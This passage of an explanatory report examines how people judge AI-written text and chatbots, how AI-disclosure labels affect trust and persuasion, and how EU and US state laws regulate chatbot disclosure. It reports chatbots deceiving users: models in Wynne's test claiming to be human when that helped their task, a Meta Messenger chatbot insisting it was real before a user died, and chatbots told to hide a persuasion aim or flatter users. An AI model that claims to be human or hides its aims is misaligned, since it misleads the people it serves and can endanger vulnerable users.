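If the shop's customers accused every sender of a long, instant reply of being a bot, about 23% of the accusations would be false. Some people would receive far more than their share of these, because customers would be judging them by the average typist. A member of staff who dictates replies, for example, might often send long ones within seconds. If such a reply were only twice as likely to come from the chatbot as from that person, the chance that a machine sent it would be 46%, not 77%.

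Readers also seem to misjudge people whose ordinary writing resembles a chatbot's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor thought being autistic might explain it and said other autistic people commonly have the same experience. An autistic student who was falsely accused by a professor called her own writing "formulaic". These accounts can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an even, formal style is weak evidence of AI use.

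Suspicion of AI use can harm a writer even when nobody makes an accusation. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed people profiles of invented freelance writers, each with a press release. Participants said whether they suspected AI use, rated the writing and said how likely they would be to hire the writer. They gave suspected writers lower ratings and said they would be less likely to hire them. The study found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and foreign freelancers more than others, but no evidence that suspicion then harmed one group more than another.

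Kadoma and colleagues did not control whom participants suspected, so some participants may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI for it. Khadpe and colleagues randomly chose who saw the note, so their experiment is better evidence of cause. The note also made John seem less competent, at 4.09 out of 7 compared with 4.70.

Detection software doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether AI wrote a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% as AI, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those researchers may have used AI, so some of the flags may have been correct. Essays written before ChatGPT are a better test of false positives, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero flagged few of them.

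Detectors can also be fooled. When the researchers ran AI-written abstracts through a program that makes text seem more human, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. Among these texts, a flag was more common on an original abstract than on a disguised machine one, so treating it as proof of AI would have been worse than ignoring it. The detectors also flagged many human abstracts that a language model had only lightly edited (64 to 80% for Pangram and 38 to 49% for GPTZero). If someone used AI to tidy their grammar, a flag may correctly indicate AI use but still mislead readers about who did the thinking.

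### Do humanlike machines make people seem less human?

People may also come to think less of human minds in general. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, proposed that when a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to the category "human", and their idea of that category shifts a little towards the machine. Because they still credit the machine with much less of a mind than a person, people in general then seem slightly less human.

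Researchers ran five preregistered studies on whether seeing more of a mind in machines makes people more accepting of harsh treatment of workers. In the first, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind and were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes. In the fourth, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or poor at understanding emotions. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a prize draw. In the fifth, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant and could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human service staff.

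| Measure | AI seemed more emotional | AI seemed less emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Support for harsh treatment of workers (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Humanness of an ordinary person (0 to 100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Humanness of a service operator (0 to 100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| Gave away the bonus | 37% | 50% |

The differences in humanness were small, and the comparison texts may have caused some of them. In the fourth study, the article about unemotional AI praised "intrinsic human empathy", which could have raised readers' opinion of people. In the fifth, only the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned transferring the customer to a human operator, which may have reminded readers of the staff who would benefit from the fund.

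The third study had a better comparison. Each of 651 people read a description of an AI therapist that responds to emotions, an AI that makes medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarises surveys. Participants then rated people in general on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant denying them more human qualities. The average was 3.12 for the therapist, 2.92 for the diagnostic AI and 2.86 for the survey program. Only the therapist differed significantly from the survey program. This suggests that apparent feeling matters more than apparent intelligence, which in terms of mind attribution means that experience matters more than agency.

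In the second study, the effect reversed when participants also read that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision. Those who saw it dance denied people fewer human qualities than those who saw it do parkour (2.83, compared with 3.16). Kim and McGill think these abilities made the robot too unlike a person to affect the category of people. A company might therefore reduce the harm by making clear how its chatbot differs from its staff.

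Participants in these studies watched or read about machines for a few minutes and answered questions immediately afterwards. None chatted with a machine, so the studies can't show whether months of texting with a chatbot would change how people treat one another. In Jacobs's thesis, people even credited themselves with more agency and experience after exposure to language models. The two findings are compatible if people protect their view of themselves but not their view of strangers, a possibility that Kim and McGill raise but did not test.

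The linguist Emily Bender objects to a more direct way of lowering people to the level of machines. In 2021 she and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models string language together by probability, without reference to meaning. People then began asking her how they could know that she wasn't one too. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Bender (2024) writes that she won't talk to people who "will not posit my humanity as a basic axiom". For her, dehumanization includes both failing to see another person as fully human and acts that express this failure.

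Her objection is moral, and likelihood ratios don't resolve it. The people who asked her to prove that she had a mind knew she was human. Since they already thought fluent language might come from a parrot, nothing she said could have satisfied them. A customer who wonders whether a stranger's message is part of a scam, by contrast, has good reason to check. But the customer can do that by phoning the shop on its published number, without asking the person typing to prove they have a mind.

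## Does telling people they are talking to an AI change how they see it?

A shop could save its customers that phone call by putting "You are chatting with an AI" at the top of the window, a notice researchers call an AI disclosure. The notice should correct customers who think they are chatting with a person, but it might also lead them to attribute less of a mind to the chatbot, feel less close to it, trust it less, tell it less about themselves or give less weight to its advice. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, someone can know that a travel adviser is a machine and still book the train it suggested.

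Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues had 22 adults chat with two partners, in random order, about subjects such as health, work and personal goals. They introduced one partner as Sam, a human research assistant, and the other as "Chatbot D12", but both were chatbots following the same script. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. They also credited Sam with more agency and experience. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it, and trusted the two about equally.

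Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction mattered even to people who didn't believe it. That may be right, but everyone met both partners, so participants could have guessed that the researchers wanted to see how they treated a "human" and acted as they thought was expected. The researchers also changed both the name and the description, so people might have used some of the extra words even with a chatbot introduced openly as "Sam, an AI assistant". With only 22 participants, the difference in mind ratings is weak evidence at best.

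This experiment and many like it are also hard to use for predicting what a notice would do, because they compare telling people the truth with lying to them. A shop without a notice usually says nothing, rather than claiming that its chatbot is a research assistant called Sam. Customers draw their own conclusions, so the effect of a notice depends on what they would have concluded without one.

### Feeling heard

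People can feel less heard by a reply because they think an AI wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, compared replies from humans and from an AI, with and without accurate labels. The AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, reports that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when all the replies were accurately labelled.

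Other researchers have found the same effect. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and only the labels differed. Participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. The more they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. Readers likewise thought less of John's apology when they learned that AI had helped him write it.

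In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that they believed came from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. Advice labeled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability than advice labeled as AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human with AI help scored no higher than advice labeled as AI. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

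An AI label lowered ratings of advice for reliability as much as for empathy, so people may just think less of anything with "AI" written on it. A lower estimate of the sender's capacity to feel could explain the drop in empathy ratings, since readers can judge from the text whether advice is clear, but whether its author cared about them depends on who the author was. It explains the drop in reliability ratings less well, because reliability has more to do with competence.

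These differences are small, and so was the loss of closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found when they told people their partner was an AI. They could still affect whom people turn to. Participants who could choose between a human's empathy and an AI's tended to choose the human's, even though they rated the AI's more highly.

### Customers who lost interest

An older study of telephone sales, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), found a much larger effect. It analysed calls to more than 6,200 customers from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

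Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a far smaller loss in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a study of 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. They presumably wanted work, whereas few people want a sales call and many look for a reason to end one. Familiarity with AI may also have helped, since Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers who had more experience of it. But buying something and responding to an offer of work are different decisions, so comparing the two figures can't show that people have become less bothered by talking to an AI.

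Both studies used speech. A customer who answers the phone may well mistake a good artificial voice for a person, so they learn something new from the disclosure. People in typed chats today often already know they are talking to an AI.

### When people already know

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both with an "AI-generated" label. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its aim.

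Afterwards, 98 to 99% of people in every group, even the one that saw no notice, said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group that saw no notice remembered seeing a label that had not been there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the chatbot's polished, fact-filled messages had probably revealed that it was an AI.

The label itself did not noticeably change how manipulative the chatbot seemed, and any effect on how warmly people felt towards it was smaller than 5.2 points out of 100. Of those who saw the label without the instructions, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so they had not overlooked it.

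A study of more personal conversations found the same result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. About a quarter saw a banner above the whole conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." They trusted the chatbot about as much as people who saw no banner, were about as likely to want to use it again, and felt about as understood, validated and cared for. All the differences were smaller than 0.08 standard deviations.

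This differs from Yin and colleagues' finding that an AI label made people feel less heard, probably because the comparison groups believed different things. Some people in Yin's study believed that a human had written to them. Hardly anybody who opens a chat with an unlabelled chatbot in an online study now believes this, so a notice can't lower their opinion of the chatbot by correcting that mistake.

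Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether the chatbot could plan or feel. The closest measure in either study to a judgment about experience is feeling cared for, though people can feel cared for by something they know cannot care. The banner did not reduce that feeling, so it probably would not have changed ratings of the chatbot's mind much either.

### Does a label make a chatbot less persuasive?

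The label did not make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. After adjusting for other differences, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Labels on written messages have done no better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about policy changed readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so distrust of the labels doesn't explain the result.

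Two experiments on conspiracy theories had different results. In both, a chatbot tried to talk people out of a belief, and the researchers varied only what they told people about the chatbot or how it wrote. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a theory about Covid-19 with a supposed AI or a supposed person, such as a journalist. The table shows how far beliefs or attitudes moved in the direction the chatbot or message argued for, on scales from 0 to 100. The figure for Ballot's human label is calculated from the published differences between groups.

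| Experiment | What people believed or read about the source | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No notice | 12.6 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI | 13.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI, with its instructions | 6.3 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI, human or no label | 9.7, with no significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | AI or "expert" (conspiracy theories only) | About 10, with no significant difference |
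| Ballot and colleagues | AI | 7.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human | 12.9 |

Boissin's "expert" label was a weak way of telling people they were talking to a human. Only 45% of the people who talked to the expert wrote comments that clearly treated it as human, and 21% suspected an AI. But excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot and colleagues found that a partner labeled human was nearly twice as persuasive as one labeled AI. They had expected the AI to be more persuasive, because people might feel less judged by a machine. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those told they were talking to a human. Doubters may be harder to persuade in general, and the researchers couldn't remove similar people from the AI group.

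Excluding these people could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The average drop in belief under the human label would have been about 11 points if the excluded people had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and still nearly 9 if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI and are especially wary when the subject is their health. Participants thought the supposed AI was less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom. Its apparent mind mattered less, since among people who believed they were debating an AI, the agency they attributed to it had almost no correlation (0.02) with how far they changed their minds.

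### Saying what the chatbot is for

A notice quoting the chatbot's instructions cut the chatbot's persuasive effect roughly in half. People who read the notice also found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that a notice changes people's reactions when it tells them something they don't know. Their participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that a campaign had told it to persuade them without admitting it.

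*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. The interface reduced how far people's beliefs shifted and lowered their trust in the chatbot, particularly their belief that it was acting in good faith.

General warnings seem less effective. Some of Ibrahim's participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot (moral trust fell by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations), but people felt just as understood, were about as convinced that they were right in their conflict, and were no more willing to make amends.

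Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. This is plausible for flattery, because people have less reason to resist someone who agrees with them than a campaign designed to change their minds. Still, the confidence intervals are compatible with either warning having reduced people's certainty that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect of quoting the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was 0.25, so the two studies' results may differ less than they seem to.

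### Does the effect of a notice last?

A notice that a chatbot is an AI could work by giving people information, in which case they need to see it only once, provided that they remember it. It could also work by interrupting a conversation in which people have begun to treat the chatbot as a person, and then it may have to appear repeatedly.

None of these experiments compares a single notice with repeated ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a card and a permanent banner together, and Ibrahim and colleagues used only a permanent banner. In both studies, people answered questions straight after one conversation. A banner that has no effect over eight turns could conceivably have one over months of use, but people also stop noticing things that are always on the screen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more effective notice might lose its effect as people get used to it.

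There is a little evidence about timing. Luo and colleagues found that the chatbot lost fewer sales when it disclosed its identity late, which suggests that customers judge a machine less harshly once they have heard what it has to offer. The effect of the manipulation warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* outlasted the conversation, at least briefly. After the researchers told everyone at the end what the chatbot's real incentive had been, people who had seen the warnings still rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than people who had only just found out.

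A useful trial would randomly assign new users of a companion app to see a notice that they are talking to an AI never, once, at regular intervals, or at the start of every conversation. After several weeks, the researchers could compare how much agency and experience users attributed to the companion and how close they felt to it. They would also need to ask whether the notices had upset anyone.

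### Could reminders do harm?

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that regular reminders that a chatbot is not human may fail to help the people most attached to one, and may hurt some of them.

People who feel close to chatbots generally know what they are. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo tells Higley (2026) that several studies show this knowledge doesn't prevent a strong attachment and may even encourage one. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or turn others at school or work against them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. On this argument, reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might lead them to reveal more and become more attached.

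The two researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that a reminder could make an isolated person feel "even more alone". Both researchers fear that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They want research on how to word reminders and when to send or withhold them, rather than an end to reminders.

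The claim that people confide more when reminded that they are talking to a machine is open to doubt. Warren-Smith's participants wrote less to the partner introduced as a chatbot, and Kleinert's wrote slightly less to a supposed AI. But those participants had just met their partners, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are concerned with people who have confided in a chatbot companion for months.

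A reminder that tells users nothing new could still upset them, because knowing something is different from having to think about it. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a letter addressed to him can still upset her. Similarly, a reminder that interrupts a user's account of a lonely weekend could hurt without correcting any mistake. Ibrahim's banner did not make people feel less cared for, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was constant rather than sudden, and the researchers did not select lonely people or measure sadness.

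The risks to isolated users and the supposed benefit of reminders are therefore both plausible, but neither has direct evidence behind it. Someone who favours reminders could answer that some people, such as children or people with dementia, may not know they are talking to an AI. For them, a reminder could correct a dangerous mistake, even if it is useless or unpleasant for most other users.

### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

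In August 2025, Reuters reported on a cognitively impaired man who had exchanged messages with one of Meta's chatbots in Facebook Messenger. The chat carried an AI label, but the chatbot's messages said it was real. He set out to meet it, fell on the way and died of his injuries.

The case shows that a label on the screen does not guarantee that a user understands they are talking to an AI. Unlike the chatbots in the label experiments, this chatbot contradicted its own label. A person who is unsure may ask the chatbot directly, as they would ask a stranger who texted them, and believe the answer.

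Other products give such answers too. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading language models, and all eight concealed that they were AI when the business running them told them to. With no instruction either way, seven claimed to be human if this helped with their task.

The case doesn't show how often this happens or what would have prevented it. The man may not have noticed the label, may not have understood it, or may have understood it at first and then trusted the messages instead. More frequent reminders would help with some of these problems but not others. If the chatbot had answered the question truthfully, that might have helped more than any label. The case also doesn't show that using Messenger caused his mistake, since he might have believed the same chatbot on a website.

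His case also says little about mind attribution, because he seems to have believed that a real person was waiting for him.

### People who know and still feel that someone is there

A clear notice can correct a user who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, if the user sees, understands and believes it. Most people in these experiments had not made this mistake, and many regular users haven't either, including some who are very attached to a chatbot.

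Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot they did not consider sentient. They liked its emotional warmth, but also its constant availability and patience, which no friend could offer. For these users, the statement "This chatbot is not human" describes part of the chatbot's appeal.

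Other users know that a chatbot is an AI and still believe it has a mind. A label saying that LaMDA was a machine would not have changed the engineer Blake Lemoine's belief. People who want company are also more inclined to see a mind in a chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano found with Replika, and a label does not make them want company less.

To change these users' minds, a notice would have to say that the chatbot cannot feel, not just that it is not human. The label experiments did not test that wording. Banks and Li came closest when they told some people that the Replika character Jackie had no mind, but this had no clear effect on how capable of feeling Jackie seemed.

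## What do disclosure laws require, and do they fit the evidence?

In France, a shop's chatbot must now tell a customer who asks about a missing order that it is an AI, but in Colorado it may not have to, even after the state's chatbot law takes effect in January 2027. That law exempts chatbots that keep to a narrow topic, and the Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) give a status update about a purchase as an example of such a topic.

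Some laws require only a notice at the start of a conversation. Others add regular reminders, forbid the chatbot from claiming to be human, or limit how humanlike it may be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states in 2026.

### The European notice

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly informed, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities will do most of the enforcing.

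In July 2026, the Commission explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions will not be enough, nor will calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

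The duty does not cover messages that a person sends with AI help. If a shop employee properly reviews an AI-written apology and sends it, the shop need not mention the AI. A European customer who sees no notice may still be reading text written by AI. Systems built only for research are also exempt, so scientists can still run Turing tests.

### What can "obvious" mean in a chat window?

A company can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. This standard comes from European consumer law. To apply it, the company works out who is likely to use the chatbot, then considers whether an average member of that audience would recognise it as an AI.

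The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It wants "almost no doubt left", and points out that people can know that chatbots exist without recognising the one they are talking to. It accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not for a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people might take for a person's. It also rejects the exception for any chatbot open to the public if some users, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, would be less likely to realise that it is a chatbot.

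That last condition probably decides most cases. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised the AI without a notice, which might well satisfy a test based on the average person. But if 1% of a million users were mistaken, those 10,000 people could include the ones who could be harmed most, like the man who set out to meet a Facebook Messenger chatbot.

How obvious a chatbot is also depends on more than the model. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, a persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human. The Commission accordingly tells companies to consider writing style and profile pictures. But a shop can rewrite a chatbot's persona in an afternoon, long after its developer decided it needed no notice. Anyone relying on the exception would have to test the chatbot in the form customers see and repeat the test after each change, which is much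 more work than adding a one-line notice.

Whether California's companion-chatbot law requires a notice depends on a "reasonable person" standard, whereas Washington requires one in all contexts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A companion app that nearly everyone recognises as an AI might therefore need a notice in Paris and Seattle but not in Los Angeles.

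Notices could also lead readers to trust any chat that lacks one. Suppose 30% of the chats someone has with strangers come from chatbots, and 95% of those chatbots carry a notice. A chat without a notice would have only about a 2% chance of coming from a chatbot. Most of the chatbots without notices would belong to people who ignore the law, including fraudsters, and their messages would look more trustworthy than before. This is no reason to drop notices, but a regulator that requires them also has to pursue the chatbots without them.

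### Reminders in a conversation that never ends

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require AI disclosure, and some require it repeatedly.

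The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The table compares the notice's timing with that in Colorado's proposal of August 2026 and the European guidelines.

| Rule | First notice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, adults | Beginning of the interaction | At least every three hours |
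| Washington, known minors or chatbots aimed at minors | Beginning of the interaction | At least every hour |
| Colorado proposal, adults | First interaction of each calendar day | Every three hours, or a permanent notice |
| Colorado proposal, minors | Permanent notice | Always visible |
| EU guidelines, most chatbots | Before the first interaction | Usually nothing |
| EU guidelines, companions and other riskier uses | Before the first interaction | "Periodic reminders", with no set interval |

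A rule requiring disclosure at the beginning of an interaction suits phone calls better than text threads. People rarely say hello and goodbye when they text, and a thread with a companion chatbot may run for years. Colorado's proposal deals with this by treating each calendar day as the start of a new interaction. It also defines a continuous interaction as one that persists despite temporary pauses, even across several threads or chatbot characters.

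The three-hour interval is harder to apply. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who typed to ChatGPT averaged 4.35 minutes a day. At that rate, reaching three hours would take about six weeks. If the clock restarts whenever someone puts the phone down, most of them would never see the second notice. If it keeps running between sessions, they might see several notices a day without having typed for long.

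Other governments have proposed different intervals. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI every 30 minutes. In draft rules on humanlike AI services from December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. None of the experiments on labels compared intervals, so they give no reason to prefer any of these.

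Colorado's proposal for minors would keep the notice on the screen at all times, so it doesn't need to specify how often to repeat it. The notice must be separate from the conversation and at least as large as any other text on the interface. On a device without a screen, the chatbot must play the notice louder than the conversation. Colorado officials revised the proposal in October, so these details may change. The European Commission, by contrast, worries about "banner blindness", in which people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it.

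### Forbidding chatbots to say they are human

Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from "claiming to be human, including when asked". They must also prevent any other output that conflicts with the notice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the same duties in its summary. Tobey and colleagues consider Washington's law the strictest of the twelve on this point, because several other states forbid such claims only to minors.

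The European Commission similarly wants a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. Colorado's proposal requires an answer when a user asks.

The wording of Washington's ban covers more than the sentence "I am human". A companion chatbot that writes "sorry, was in the shower" claims to have a body, which conflicts with the notice. But a chatbot makes no claim by typing in lower case, misspelling a word or pausing for twenty seconds, although judges in Turing tests have taken all of these as signs of a person. Companies can therefore obey the ban and still make a chatbot text like a person.

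Role play is a difficult case. A user may ask a companion to play a human detective and then ask, within the story, whether the detective is a robot. The law forbids a false answer, but a truthful one would spoil the scene. Because the law requires only "reasonable measures", a chatbot may be allowed to stay in character while the notice remains on the screen, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

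### New York's limits on simulated feeling

New York goes further for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. Several of them, such as promoting suicide, have little to do with seeming human. These do:

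- suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting what it writes as its own "personal opinions or emotional appeals"
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions, unless it is responding directly to what the user wrote
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
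- deceiving minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature"

The law covers any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which seems to include general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions. A customer-service chatbot is exempt if it cannot discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also add features to the list, so New York could later restrict typing dots or artificial delays for minors if it decides they simulate companionship.

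Much depends on how strictly New York reads the list in its chatbot law. Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" counts as flattery. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text dropped that limit. A history exercise in which a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln also appears to break the rule about human characters.

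Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites two harder cases from the Future of Privacy Forum. In one, a child confides in a chatbot, and it replies that it is proud of the child for speaking up. A regulator might treat that reply as support or as flattery. In the other, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the previous day's conversation to warn the child.

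California's newer law on children's chatbots, SB 1119, is more lenient. Brinsa says it generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, and adds risk assessments and independent audits. If something goes wrong, a company can point to its precautions. In New York, it is unclear whether a single unexpected message would violate the law.

### Which mistakes could these duties correct?

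A user may think a chatbot is a person, think it has a mind, or become attached to it while believing neither. The table gives a judgment of how well each duty fits these situations, based on the experiments with labels, descriptions and companions.

| Duty | Mistaking it for a person | Attributing a mind to it | Becoming attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Good fit, if the user reads and believes it | Poor fit | Poor fit |
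| Repeated reminders | Useful for people who forget or did not understand | Poor fit | Doubtful, and might upset some users |
| No claims to be human | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Limits on humanlike behaviour | Some help | Plausible but untested | Best fit, but untested |

The ban on claiming to be human addresses the clearest problem. Most of the models in Wynne's test claimed to be human without being told to, if it helped with their task. Someone who asks "are you real?" already has doubts and is paying attention, so a true answer should have more effect than a banner they have stopped noticing. A true answer would also have removed the contradiction between the label and the messages in the Messenger case.

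However, American lawmakers have mostly applied these duties to the wrong chatbots if the aim is to stop people from mistaking chatbots for humans. People who install a companion app generally know what it is. A customer using a shop's chat window has more reason to expect a human, yet every state law except Hawaii's has exceptions for chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. Europe's rule covers both companion apps and customer service chatbots. The American approach makes more sense if the aim is to protect people from unhealthy attachment. But telling attached users that the chatbot is an AI is a weak remedy, because they already know.

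A notice is also a poor way to change what people believe about a chatbot's mind. Telling people that a chatbot is not human leaves open whether it can think or feel, and even Chen and colleagues' video explaining how language models generate text did not lower viewers' ratings of the models' mental capacities. New York's law instead restricts what the chatbot can suggest. That approach is plausible because the same researchers found that describing language models as companions raised those ratings, and a chatbot that talks about its own sadness might have a similar effect. But adults who chatted with the Replika character Jackie still rated its capacity to feel near the bottom of the scale, so such a law may have little to correct in most adults. Children could be more easily persuaded, though those two studies can't show it.

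New York's rule also bars chatbots from suggesting that they have feelings, although philosophers still debate whether they do. A chatbot under this rule will deny having feelings whether or not it has them. Andrews and Birch's argument implies that such denials were already weak evidence, and legally requiring them removes what little value they had. This hardly affects the protection of children, but it would make chatbots' reports about themselves less useful to anyone who later hoped to learn from them.

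Attachment seems to depend more on how a chatbot behaves than on what users think it is. People feel close to a chatbot that makes them feel understood, and the banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not make them feel less cared for. Limits on behaviour therefore address the cause more directly than disclosure does. Washington's bill requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent eight manipulative techniques with minors, including simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end the conversation and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents. These restrictions are narrower than New York's ban on flattery and opinions, and a chatbot could follow them and still be friendly.

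Heavy users told Manoli and colleagues that they valued, among other things, a companion's patience and constant availability, which neither state restricts. A child could become attached to a chatbot that never flatters or claims to have feelings, simply because it answers at two in the morning. Researchers could measure the effect of the limits by comparing teenagers' use of the same apps in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after January 2027.

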